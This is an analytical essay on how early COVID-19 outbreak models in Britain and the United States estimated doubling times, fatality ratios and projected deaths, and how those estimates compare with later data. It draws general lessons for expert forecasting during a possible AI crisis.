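# How Well Early COVID-19 Models Performed, and What That Implies for Forecasting in an AI Crisis

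## What early outbreak models estimate and how they are judged

An outbreak model is a set of equations or a computer simulation that uses assumptions about how a disease spreads to estimate infections, hospital admissions and deaths. In early 2020, when doctors had known of COVID-19 for only a few weeks, governments used such models to help decide whether to close schools, stop gatherings and keep people at home. How well those models performed matters beyond epidemiology because governments may have to rely on equally hurried expert forecasts in an emergency involving artificial intelligence (AI).

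An AI crisis could begin with an AI incident, meaning that an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. It could also begin with a capability jump, meaning a sudden rise in what AI systems can do or the discovery of an ability they already had. In either case, officials might have to act on an incomplete count of a fast-growing problem, such as compromised computers, before anyone could measure whether their first steps had worked. Forecasters would also have few earlier cases to check their methods against, much as epidemiologists did with a new coronavirus.

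### The position in mid-March 2020

In an emergency, the British government takes scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer. SAGE gets its epidemic modelling from a subgroup of mostly academic modellers, the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational (SPI-M-O). According to *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021), at least two teams analysed each policy question independently before the group agreed a consensus. This was hard to manage in the first weeks because, according to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official British report on the pandemic, only the larger groups could move people onto COVID-19 quickly. One of these was Imperial College London's COVID-19 Response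 Team, whose member Neil Ferguson also sat on SAGE. In the United States, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts of deaths that drew considerable criticism.

SAGE had little data to work with in March 2020. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), the record of its meeting on 13 March, shows that community testing ended that day so that laboratories could concentrate on hospitals, health workers and suspected clusters. Data reached the modellers five to seven days late, and SAGE had just concluded that Britain had more cases than previously thought. By the afternoon of 17 March, the country had 1,950 confirmed cases, 87 patients in intensive care and capacity for 6,084 tests a day, according to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020). Modelling suggested that London could run out of intensive-care beds by early April. Reliable data on the restrictions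 already announced would take two to three weeks to arrive, and SAGE expected severe pressure on hospitals within that time. It advised closing schools without waiting for the data. On 23 March the government banned all non-essential contact.

### From confirmed cases to expected deaths

Most early estimates rest on four quantities. The doubling time is how long the number of infections takes to double at the current growth rate. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and R0 is its value when nobody is immune and nothing is done to slow the spread. The infection fatality ratio (IFR) is the share of all infected people, detected or not, who die. The detection share is the fraction of true cases that testing has found, which can be very small. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (10 February 2020) put the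 true number of cases in China at at least ten times the confirmed number.

Suppose that a country has 2,000 confirmed cases and that testing has found one infection in 20. Then 40,000 people have been infected. With an IFR of 1%, about 400 of them will die even if transmission stops today. If the government takes another 15 days to act and infections double every five days, there will be three doublings, which bring the total to 320,000 infections and 3,200 expected deaths. If infections double every three days, there will be five doublings, which bring it to 1.28 million infections and 12,800 expected deaths. Errors in the IFR or the detection share change the estimate proportionally, but an error in the doubling time compounds, so a difference of two days quadruples the expected deaths in this example.

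An epidemic's size and its fatality rate are also hard to estimate separately, because the same number of deaths fits both a large, mild epidemic that testing has mostly missed and a smaller, deadlier one. Dorigatti, Okell and Cori (2020), in *Severity of 2019-novel coronavirus (nCoV)*, warned that surveillance tends to find the severe cases, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is. They also had limited data on the time from first symptoms to death. That delay makes a disease look less deadly, since in a growing epidemic many of the people who will die are still alive when the fatality rate is calculated.

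Detecting only a small share of infections does not bias an estimate of the doubling time if that share stays constant. If testing always finds one infection in twenty, detected cases double as quickly as infections do. A change in the share distorts the estimate. Zelner, Riou and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic*, point out that some early estimates from Wuhan relied on an unstated assumption that the share was constant. Britain changed its share by ending community testing on 13 March 2020, when the growth rate mattered most.

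### The compartment model

Many COVID-19 models extend the susceptible-exposed-infectious-recovered (SEIR) model, which divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on (E), those who can pass it on (I), and those who have recovered or died (R). This R is a count of people, not the reproduction number. The equations below come from *SEIR and SEIRS models*, part of the documentation for the disease-simulation program EMOD, and assume no births or deaths from other causes.

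$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}$$

If everyone were susceptible, each infectious person would infect β others a day. Only a fraction S/N of the population is susceptible, so the I infectious people together cause βSI/N new infections a day, and S falls by that number each day.

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \sigma E$$

The same people enter E. They become infectious at rate σ, so the average wait is 1/σ days.

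$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I \qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

They then stay infectious for 1/γ days on average before moving permanently to R. The simulation starts with a few infectious people and repeats these calculations in small time steps. To estimate deaths, the modeller multiplies new infections by the IFR and shifts the result a few weeks later.

Much follows from these few lines. An infectious person infects β people a day for 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. The number of people carrying the infection starts to fall once S/N drops below 1/R0, which for an R0 of 2.4 happens when 58% of the population has caught the disease. The people still infectious at that point go on to infect others, so the epidemic overshoots. The share z of the population that it finally reaches satisfies

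$$1 - z = e^{-R_0 z}$$

which gives 80% for an R0 of 2, 88% for 2.4 and 94% for 3. In SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), of 2 March, the group gave "around 80%" for a reproduction number of 2 to 3, the bottom of that range. The length of the latent period has no effect on the total. It only slows the epidemic down.

Nobody observes R0, as Zelner and colleagues stress. Modellers infer it, often from the doubling time. Early on, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate r equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time, and the SEIR equations imply that

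$$R_0 = \left(1 + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\left(1 + \frac{r}{\gamma}\right)$$

*Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* uses an average latent period (the time from infection to becoming infectious) of 5.28 days and an average infectious period of 2.9 days. With these averages, the plain equations give an R0 of 2.4 for a doubling time of five days and 3.7 for a doubling time of three days. The paper also uses a latent period that varies less from person to person than in the plain equations, and that change alone raises the two R0 values to 2.8 and 5.1. Two competent teams can therefore report quite different values of R0 from the same growth in cases, which is one reason to prefer the doubling time when the question is how many days are left.

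The model represents a restriction on contacts as a lower β. Because infections grow exponentially, delaying a restriction means it has to last longer. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues considered the relaxation of British rules over Christmas 2020. If R is 2 while people mix freely and 0.8 under lockdown, each day of mixing requires five days of lockdown to bring infections back to their starting level.

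### Simulated individuals and fitted curves

The plain SEIR model assumes that everyone is equally susceptible and equally likely to meet everyone else. An individual-based simulation relaxes these assumptions by giving each person an age, a home and a place to go during the day. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a simulation that their group had built for pandemic influenza. The program distributes a synthetic population according to real population density, assigns people to households, schools and workplaces, and then draws at random who infects whom. About a third of transmission takes place at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere. The team introduced infections at an exponentially growing rate from early January 2020, and adjusted that rate until the simulated epidemic matched the deaths recorded by 14 March.

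The extra detail lets modelers represent a particular policy. For household quarantine, Ferguson and colleagues assumed that half of the affected households would comply, that contacts inside those homes would double and that their contacts in the community would fall by 75%. In a plain SEIR model, they would have had to combine all of this into a guess about β. But the detailed models require many such assumptions, and Zelner and colleagues note that models of this type are often difficult or impossible to fit to data.

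The simulation's detail affects the estimated death toll less than one might expect. With an R0 of 2.4 and no restrictions, 81% of people were infected in the simulation, compared with 88% under the simple equation. Multiplying 81% of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people by the team's IFR of 0.9% gives about 470,000 deaths, which is within 10% of the 510,000 in *Report 9*.

IHME's first model did not represent transmission. As Zelner and colleagues describe it, the model fitted a bell-shaped curve to deaths over time, used data from China to estimate how restrictions had changed the height and date of the peak, and applied the result to other places as their deaths accumulated. Because a bell curve falls as steeply as it rises, and deaths were rising fast almost everywhere, the model implied a much faster fall than other models did. IHME later replaced it with a partly compartmental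 model. Curve-fitting needs few assumptions about biology, but it has no β to change, so it can estimate the effect of an unprecedented policy only by analogy with some other place. *Epidemiological models and COVID-19* (Iranzo and Pérez-González, 2021) compares compartment models with individual-based ones and concludes that the choice must depend on the case and on whether the aim is to predict, explain or intervene. That seems right for fitted curves as well.

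### Nowcasts, forecasts, projections and worst cases

The same model can produce several kinds of statement, and a number that is wrong as one kind may be perfectly good as another.

A nowcast is an estimate of the present situation, corrected for delays and undetected cases. For example, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) estimated on 20 March that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days. A nowcast is right if it agrees with the fuller data that arrive later for the same dates. Even a good nowcast describes the recent past. *Chapter 5* puts the lag in published estimates of R at two to three weeks.

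A forecast is a statement of what will happen, including the effects of whatever governments and frightened citizens do in the meantime, and anyone can later score it against the outcome. On 2 March, SPI-M-O warned that even preliminary forecasts for Britain would come "weeks and not days" after widespread outbreaks began, so its advice in mid-March rested largely on other kinds of statements.

A projection describes what would happen if its stated assumptions held. The figure of 510,000 deaths is a projection because it assumes no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, a case Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. If ministers then impose restrictions and far fewer people die, the lower toll neither confirms nor refutes the projection. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) separates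 the error caused by wrong assumptions from the error the model would have made had its assumptions been correct. To measure the second, the paper uses only the weeks and scenarios in which the assumptions stayed close to events, 31% of the total. In March 2020, when policy changed within days, such a test would have had very little data to use.

The statement in *Chapter 5* that "Modelling is not forecasting" is too strong as a general rule, though it is a fair warning about scenarios that run for months. The same chapter lists short-term forecasts among SPI-M-O's standard products. A modeller who gives a number for next week's deaths, assuming that little will change in a week, has made a claim that others can check.

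A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario for planning. It works if actual outcomes seldom exceed it and it is plausible enough to justify the expense of preparing, so an outcome well below it does not make it wrong. Imperial College London's *Timing and local triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), dated 5 March, carries a later note that its worst-case results are not a forecast of what was most likely. But the worst case was closer to a forecast than the note suggests. It used an IFR of 1%, while SPI-M-O's best estimate on 2 March was 0.5% to 1%, and *Report 9* used a central figure of 0.9% on 16 March.

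### Intervals, coverage and calibration

A forecast of exactly 150 deaths next week will almost certainly be wrong, so forecasters give a prediction interval, a range said to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals have a coverage of about 80%. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls a forecaster overconfident if coverage is below the stated level and underconfident if it is above.

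Both ideas need many forecasts. One outcome outside one 95% interval proves little, and a team facing a new disease has no record of forecasting it. Large samples can also mislead. *EpiFlow*, for example, computes coverage across locations on a single date. A surprise such as a new variant may push the outcome outside the interval in most locations at once, so forecasts for fifty American states provide much less evidence than fifty independent tests would.

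Coverage alone is easy to game, since an interval from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to judge epidemic forecasts with the interval score, which also penalizes width. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and an outcome y, the score is the width u − l plus 2/α times the distance by which y falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval of 100 to 200 deaths, 2/α is 10. If 150 people die, the score is 100. If 250 die, it is 100 + 10 × 50 = 600. A wider 80% interval of 50 to 300 scores 250 in both cases, so it does worse if 150 people die and much better if 250 die. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the range they actually believe.

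Most intervals leave out some of the uncertainty in a projection. Zelner and colleagues distinguish chance events, imperfect knowledge of quantities such as the incubation period, and the possibility that the structure of the model is wrong. A team can account for the first two by running its own model thousands of times, but not for the third. Howerton and colleagues found that intervals were too narrow in US projections from 2021 and 2022, even after excluding weeks when the assumptions had failed. The median model's 95% intervals contained only 40% of weekly case counts. The intervals of an ensemble, a single projection made by combining several models, contained 79%.

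## First estimates of speed and severity, January to March 2020

### Sizing the Wuhan outbreak from exported cases

By mid-January 2020, China had reported 41 cases of a new pneumonia in Wuhan. On 13 January Thailand reported the first case outside China, and Ferguson's team at Imperial College London started work the same day. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023), given to the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains that an infected traveller was unlikely to turn up abroad unless Wuhan had far more than 41 infections. If it had hundreds or thousands, people were probably infecting one another as well as catching the virus at animal markets.

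The team estimated the number of cases in Wuhan without an epidemic model, by dividing the number of cases found abroad by the chance that an infected person in Wuhan would fly abroad and test positive there. According to The Hindu, the calculation assumed that Wuhan's airport served a population of 19 million and that an infection took 10 days on average to be detected. The published results imply about 3,300 international passengers a day. The chance was therefore 10 × 3,300 / 19,000,000, or roughly 1 in 575, so each case found abroad implied about 575 in Wuhan.

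In *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) used three cases abroad to estimate that 1,723 people in Wuhan had fallen ill by 12 January, with a 95% interval of 427 to 4,471. Five days later, in an update under the same title, they used seven cases to estimate that 4,000 had fallen ill by 18 January, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. They warned readers not to conclude that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because there were few exported cases and countries were slow to report them.

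China's disease-control agency later counted 6,174 people who had fallen ill by 20 January, and Ferguson thinks his team's estimates compare well with this. The comparison makes the estimates look a little better than they were, because both figures leave out most infections. The first three patients found abroad had all gone to hospital, so the method estimated only the number of cases about as serious as theirs, and China was testing mainly people who were severely ill. The slow reporting also affected the estimates. By 28 January other countries had found 16 cases in people who fell ill by 19 January, for which the same formula gives about 9,000 cases, near the top of the second range.

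Estimates of all infections, including mild ones, were higher, but there is no true count to check them against. Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021), in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, estimated that Wuhan had 21,022 infections between 1 and 22 January, of which 5% were detected. *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* gives 18,829 infections for 10 to 23 January, with an interval from 3,761 to 38,808. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* collects published estimates ranging from 12,400 by 22 January to 75,815 by 25 January.

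This hardly mattered for the decision at hand. The official count was about 40 times too low by the team's central estimate, and about 10 times too low even at the bottom of the interval. A crude calculation from three cases was enough to show that China was missing most of the outbreak. Tom Irving of SPI-M-O's secretariat doubted that more than 1,000 people could have been ill enough for hospital without anyone noticing. Ferguson (2023) replies in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that Wuhan had very few tests at the time and may have had a higher threshold for hospital admission than Thailand or Japan did.

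### The doubling time in successive documents

SPI-M-O wrote on 3 February, and repeated a week later, that cases in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, were doubling every 3–5 days. By 2 March its best estimate for Wuhan was 4–6 days. On 13 March SAGE accepted that Britain had more cases than it had thought, but it did not change its view of how fast the epidemic was growing. *SAGE 15 minutes* still describes the country as on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak". When Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked people in mid-March to avoid pubs and offices, he warned in a speech transcribed by Rev (2020) that cases "could double every five or six days". The same figure appears in SAGE's minutes of 16 March, which the online magazine Reaction later quoted.

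Estimates of faster growth were already circulating. On 17 March Ferguson gave a journalist a new baseline doubling time of 4.3 days, according to *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (Peston, 2020). Three days later Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues at the University of Manchester sent SAGE a four-page paper, *UK covid-19 predictions*. They fitted an exponential curve to Britain's cumulative confirmed cases and got a doubling time of 2.77 days and an R0 of about 4.5. They projected that the health service would run out of intensive-care capacity in 10 days if growth continued. SAGE revised its estimate at its next meeting, on 23 March. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) gives a doubling time of 3 to 4 days for intensive-care patients.

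| Date (2020) | Source | Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | SPI-M-O | Cases in Hubei | 3–5 days |
| 2 March | SPI-M-O | Cases in Wuhan | 4–6 days |
| 16 March | SAGE minutes, quoted by Reaction | UK cases | 5–6 days |
| 17 March | Ferguson, quoted by Peston | UK baseline | 4.3 days |
| 18 March | *SAGE 17 minutes* | UK epidemic before restrictions took effect | 5–7 days |
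| 20 March | SPI-M-O | UK intensive-care cases | 3–5 days |
| 20 March | Pellis and colleagues | UK confirmed cases | 2.77 days |
| 23 March | *SAGE 18 minutes* | UK intensive-care patients | 3–4 days |
| Mid-March, estimated in 2023 | Ferguson | UK epidemic | 3.7–4.2 days |

If Ferguson's retrospective figure is about right, the first range in the table was a good estimate. The official numbers then moved away from it over six weeks, and were furthest off in the week when ministers were deciding what to close.

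### Why the estimates differed

Some of the slow figures came from Wuhan. *Risk for Transportation of 2019 Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19) from Wuhan to Cities*, for example, uses a doubling time of 7.38 days. The systematic review found doubling times of 6.4 to 7.4 days in the three studies that journals had published by then, and 2.9 to 4.6 days in two preprints, so readers who trusted only published papers would have got the slower estimates. The Manchester group suggested, as an unverified theory, that Wuhan's epidemic seemed to grow more slowly because huge numbers of people, some of them infected, left the city for the Chinese New Year. The group estimated daily growth rates of 0.18 for Wuhan alone and 0.22 to 0.24 for all of China, which give doubling times of 3.9 days and about 3 days. On those figures, the effect exists but is too small to explain a doubling time of six days instead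 of three.

Changes in testing pushed British estimates in the other direction. The cumulative count of confirmed cases rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, a doubling time of 3.1 days. Over roughly the same period, the average number of tests a day rose from 1,956 to 5,255. If infections were doubling every four days, they would have grown 3.4-fold that week, while the count grew 4.8-fold. A rise of about 44% in the share of infections detected would have been enough to account for the difference. Ferguson thinks something like this happened.

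The Manchester group disagreed in *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020), finding doubling times of about three days or less in most of the European countries they examined. They argued that a burst of extra testing could distort measured growth for a few days at most, and was unlikely to do so in every country at once. Surveillance was expanding across Europe in the same weeks, however, which weakens the second argument. Their better evidence is that hospital and intensive-care admissions in Italy, which depend much less on who gets a test, grew about as fast as confirmed cases.

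British hospital data suggest a doubling time somewhere in between. New hospital diagnoses in England doubled every 3.7 days from 16 to 22 March, but about a tenth of hospital trusts did not report before the 21st, so part of that growth may come from trusts starting to report. Comparing whole weeks is safer. Hospitals diagnosed 2,836 patients in the week to 22 March and 9,117 in the week after, a doubling time of 4.2 days. At the Manchester rate, they would have diagnosed about 16,300 in the second week. The first restrictions may have slowed growth slightly that week, as Ferguson concedes. Even so, the doubling time looks closer to four days than three.

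The R0 of 4.5 depended as much on assumptions as on data. The Manchester paper converted a doubling time of 3.85 days into an R0 of 3.07, whereas Ferguson's team paired a doubling time of 3.8 days with an R0 of 2.6. In their later paper, Pellis and colleagues found that a growth rate of 0.25 a day was compatible with R0 values from 2 to 4 or more, depending mainly on how much people transmit the virus before they have symptoms.

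Delays and narrow testing rules also made the epidemic look smaller than it was. Until March, Britain tested mainly travellers and their contacts. When SAGE's February minutes recorded that all eight British cases had caught the virus overseas, Ferguson objected because people who had not been abroad did not qualify for a test. On 11 March, the most detailed list available to modellers contained 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. If that number had doubled every three days, it would have reached about 160 by 21 March, but hospitals reported 2,156. Ferguson estimates that the epidemic was about two weeks ahead of the list.

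### The dispute over when SAGE corrected its figure

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs at a hearing in July 2020 that the modelling subgroup had seen in mid-March that the doubling time was down to three days, and that SAGE had responded by advising that the remaining measures come in as soon as possible. He thought this was on 16 or 18 March (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, hearing transcript, 2020).

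The minutes do not support Vallance on the doubling time. SAGE was still using 5–6 days on 16 March and 5–7 days on the 18th, and the shorter range first appears in SPI-M-O's statement of the 20th. The minutes of 13 March do support his other statement to the MPs, that the epidemic was further advanced than the modellers had thought. In its closing submission to the Inquiry, the Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, lists three things that changed SAGE's understanding in the week before 16 March: a better grasp of the lag in the data, more cases than expected in hospital and GP surveillance, and modelling which showed that critical care would run out of capacity. The list does not include the speed of growth. It seems likely that SAGE corrected its estimate of the epidemic's size first and its estimate of the speed a week later, and that Vallance treated the two corrections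 as one. He may also have remembered the doubling time as shorter than the estimates made at the time. Jeremy Farrar, another SAGE participant, later told a House of Commons hearing that the epidemic was doubling every two to three days by the middle or end of March, which is faster than any SAGE or SPI-M-O figure in the documents above.

The minutes are good evidence of when a number entered the official text, but not of what people in the room believed. Ferguson attended the meeting on 18 March, a day after giving Peston a doubling time of 4.3 days, and the minutes record no disagreement. He recalls that around 10 March he and John Edmunds, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, estimated the number of infections from deaths by assuming that the epidemic grew tenfold in two weeks, which is a doubling time of 4.2 days. Ferguson says that SAGE's summaries gave more weight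 to agreement than to the range of views. Vallance often went straight from SAGE to ministers and briefed them orally, so the minutes cannot establish what he told them.

Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, gave another explanation to Research Professional News in June 2020. Modellers in the subgroup had told him that several teams fitted British data and estimated a doubling time of about three days, but that these estimates "never found consensus within the group". Some also complained that certain teams had more influence than others. The health department replied that data were limited in early March and that its estimates had changed with the science. Yates's account is second-hand and names no one, but the Manchester paper shows that at least one team had such an estimate by 20 March.

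### The arithmetic of the error

A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d* in *t* days. The table compares growth at doubling times of 5.5 days (the midpoint of SAGE's 5–6 days), four days (the retrospective estimate, rounded) and three days (the shortest estimate made at the time, rounded).

| Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Growth in 21 days | Days until 16 times as many |
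|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 days | 6-fold | 14-fold | 22 |
| 4 days | 11-fold | 38-fold | 16 |
| 3 days | 25-fold | 128-fold | 12 |

A planner who assumed a doubling time of 5.5 days when it was really three would have prepared for a quarter of the patients who arrived after two weeks, and a ninth of those who arrived after three. If it was really four days, the planner would have prepared for about half the patients after two weeks and just over a third after three, which is still a serious error but a much smaller one. Critics who quote the three-day figure are using the fastest growth in the estimated range.

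The time left before a hospital fills up is proportional to the doubling time, as the last column shows. This makes the date of a crisis easier to estimate than its size. The Manchester group assumed, based on Italian evidence, that one in ten confirmed cases would need intensive care, but the proportion in Britain on 17 March was below one in twenty. Halving the assumed proportion delays the projected crisis by one doubling time, which is less than three days at the growth rate the group used.

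Officials also could not wait to find out who was right, because hospital admissions lagged behind infections. Pellis and colleagues estimated the average lag at nine days or more everywhere they looked except Singapore. On 13 March, Britain asked people with symptoms to isolate, and daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold over the next nine days before growth began to slow.

### How deadly the disease was

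On 23 January the World Health Organization's emergency committee reported that 4% of Chinese cases were dying. This was a case fatality ratio, the share of people with recognised illness who die, which is a poor guide to the IFR when most infections go unnoticed. SPI-M-O wrote on 3 February that the ratio was "very unlikely to be higher than 3%". A week later it said only that the disease was probably deadlier than seasonal flu and less deadly than SARS.

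Imperial's team used repatriation flights to estimate what share of infections in Wuhan was being detected. Between 29 January and 8 February, 12 flights took foreign citizens home from the city, and their home countries tested everyone on board. The results suggested that about 1% of people in Wuhan were carrying the virus at the peak in late January. If an infected person tests positive for 14 days, about 0.07% of the population was catching it each day. Comparing that with confirmed cases, the team estimated that 1 in 19 infections was being detected, with an interval from 1 in 10 to 1 in 35. It also estimated that 18% of detected cases were dying, so the IFR was roughly 18% divided by 19. On 10 February the team published an estimate of 0.8–0.9%. By early March it had revised this to 0.7% for China and, after allowing for an older population, to 0.9% for Britain, with an interval of 0.4%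 to 1.4%.

Researchers later used antibody surveys to estimate how many people had caught the virus in the first wave. One of these surveys, Imperial's own REACT study, gave an IFR for England of 0.9% without care-home deaths and 1.43% with them. The other estimates that Ferguson cites run from 1.07% to 1.57%. He considers the early estimate confirmed, which is fair for people living outside care homes, but it was low for the population as a whole, and the highest later estimates lie just above its uncertainty interval. Even the largest is only 1.7 times the early estimate, and in mid-March the epidemic grew by that factor in about three days.

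An error of that size could not have changed the strategy. A tenfold error would have, because with an IFR of 0.1% the projected British death toll without restrictions would have been about 50,000 instead of 500,000, making it much more attractive to let the epidemic run more slowly.

Estimates of hospital demand were rougher. On 1 March, a meeting of modellers and clinicians agreed to assume that 8% of infected people would need hospital care and that 15% of those patients would need intensive care. Within two weeks, these estimates had changed to 4.4% and 30%. The two changes nearly offset each other, so the share of infected people expected to need intensive care only rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. For ordinary beds, the new estimates implied about five admissions for each death, but the actual ratio in the first wave was 3.1.

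### Waiting for agreement

SAGE and SPI-M-O discussed Imperial's IFR estimate in the week it came out. Some members doubted that it was reliable, that it applied to Britain, or that it was wise to depend on one group. In its statement of 17 February, SPI-M-O called the IFR difficult to estimate and gave no figure. SAGE accepted 1% for planning in the last week of February. After the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had produced its own estimate, SPI-M-O gave a range of 0.5% to 1% in its statement of 2 March. SAGE approved the details between 3 and 10 March.

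Ferguson describes this as a three-week delay followed by another week. By his own dates, SAGE took a little over two weeks to accept 1%, SPI-M-O took three to print a number, and the whole process lasted four. In his second statement he blames the practice of "requiring comparable estimates from multiple independent groups". In his first, much longer statement he is less certain and finds no clear cause beyond caution. He adds that SAGE adopted 1% as a reasonable worst case although his team thought it close to the most likely value, which may have led officials to expect something milder.

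The case for consensus goes back to an official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which asked for ministers to receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". The Government Office for Science argues that advisers on their way into a crisis meeting need something short and usable, and that agreement improves the advice. When one team's estimate differs from the rest, the other teams question it, and often find that the team has used different data or assumptions. If the estimate holds up, the group states lower confidence to reflect the disagreement.

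This argument is persuasive when several teams are already estimating the same quantity. In February only one team had an IFR estimate, so waiting for a second meant giving ministers no number. Checking that team's estimate was reasonable, because it relied on data from 12 planeloads of passengers. But the second estimate, 0.5%, came from the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship, whose passengers Ferguson thought unusually healthy for their age. It lowered the bottom of the official range, whereas later evidence suggested a higher IFR. SPI-M-O could have reported Imperial's figure in February as one team's unconfirmed estimate while continuing to check it.

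The promise to express disagreement as lower confidence was not kept in March 2020, when it mattered most. The minutes of 18 March describe a doubling time of 5 to 7 days as "reasonable", but they give no confidence level and do not mention that anyone had a faster estimate. The example that the Government Office for Science gives, with a confidence level beside each claim, dates from September 2020.

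## Imperial College's Report 9 re-run and tested

The early estimates of speed and severity went into *Report 9*, which Imperial's team published on 16 March 2020. It projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no restrictions and nobody changed their behaviour. Neither figure includes the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause. The report mainly compared two responses, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1, so infections continue until enough people are immune. Suppression pushes R below 1 and keeps it there until a vaccine arrives, which the team thought could take 18 months or more.

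### Assumptions and scenarios

Ferguson and colleagues based their R0 of 2.4 on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. Their overall IFR of 0.9% is an average of risks ranging from 0.002% for children under 10 to 9.3% for people over 80. They had almost no data on how people would respond to restrictions, so they chose values they considered plausible and mostly pessimistic.

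| Measure | Assumed change in contacts | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate for 7 days | 75% fewer outside the home | 70% |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days | 75% fewer in the community, twice as many at home | 50% |
| People over 70 keep their distance | 50% fewer at work, 75% fewer elsewhere, 25% more at home | 75% |
| Everyone keeps their distance | 25% fewer at work, 75% fewer in the community, 25% more at home | All households |
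| All schools and most universities close | 50% more at home for students' families, 25% more in the community | Not applicable |

The next table gives the results for Great Britain with an R0 of 2.4. The absolute numbers for mitigation come from the appendix to the version sent to SAGE, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*.

| Strategy | Deaths | Peak intensive-care beds needed |
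|---|---|---|
| No response | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| **Mitigation for three months** | | |
| School and university closure only | 498,000–501,000 | 156,000–161,000 |
| Isolation and household quarantine | 349,000 | 85,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing by over-70s | 257,000–259,000 | 60,000–61,000 |
| The same, plus school and university closure | 347,000–363,000 | 35,000–57,000 |
| **Suppression over two years** | | |
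| Isolation, quarantine and distancing by everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| The same, plus school and university closure | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

The ranges come from varying the trigger, which is a measured threshold, agreed in advance, for government action. In the suppression runs, distancing and any closures began when weekly new intensive-care cases passed a limit, set between 60 and 400, and stopped when cases fell to a quarter of that limit. Distancing was in force for 68% to 87% of the two years. Great Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency, and even the best mitigation policy needed about 12 times that many. The team concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

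### Which projections events can test

Nobody can check the projection of 510,000 deaths against the British death toll, because it assumed no response to the epidemic and Britain did respond. Some readers have also misread the projection. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, for example, describes the British and American totals as deaths expected "by mid-April". Ferguson and colleagues expected intensive care to run out of beds as early as the second week of April, but they put the peak in daily deaths about three months away, with many more deaths after it.

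The suppression runs are easier to test, since Britain had all these measures in some form from 23 March, along with a stay-at-home order stricter than anything in the tables. In the simulation, demand for intensive care peaked about three weeks after the measures began, then fell, then rose again once the government relaxed them. Infections did fall during the lockdown and rise after it, but almost any epidemic model would give that sequence if R fell below 1 and then rose above it. The suppression runs did badly on the number of deaths, which is a harder test. Recorded deaths were well above those in the most successful scenarios and started rising earlier.

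### The Edinburgh re-run

In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice, Wynne and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh's physics school set out to reconstruct what the government could have learned from the simulation in March 2020. They used CovidSim, a public rewrite of Imperial's program, and kept the assumptions made at that time. In their preprint, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* (2020), they report reproducing the results presented to the government. They also found that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well if it had started with an R0 of about 3.5.

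This is weaker evidence than a good forecast would have been, because the Edinburgh team chose an R0 of 3.5 after seeing the data. That value is also far above the 2.0 to 2.6 that Ferguson and colleagues had tried. The March tables showed that the results changed with R0, but not what would happen at the value that later fitted best.

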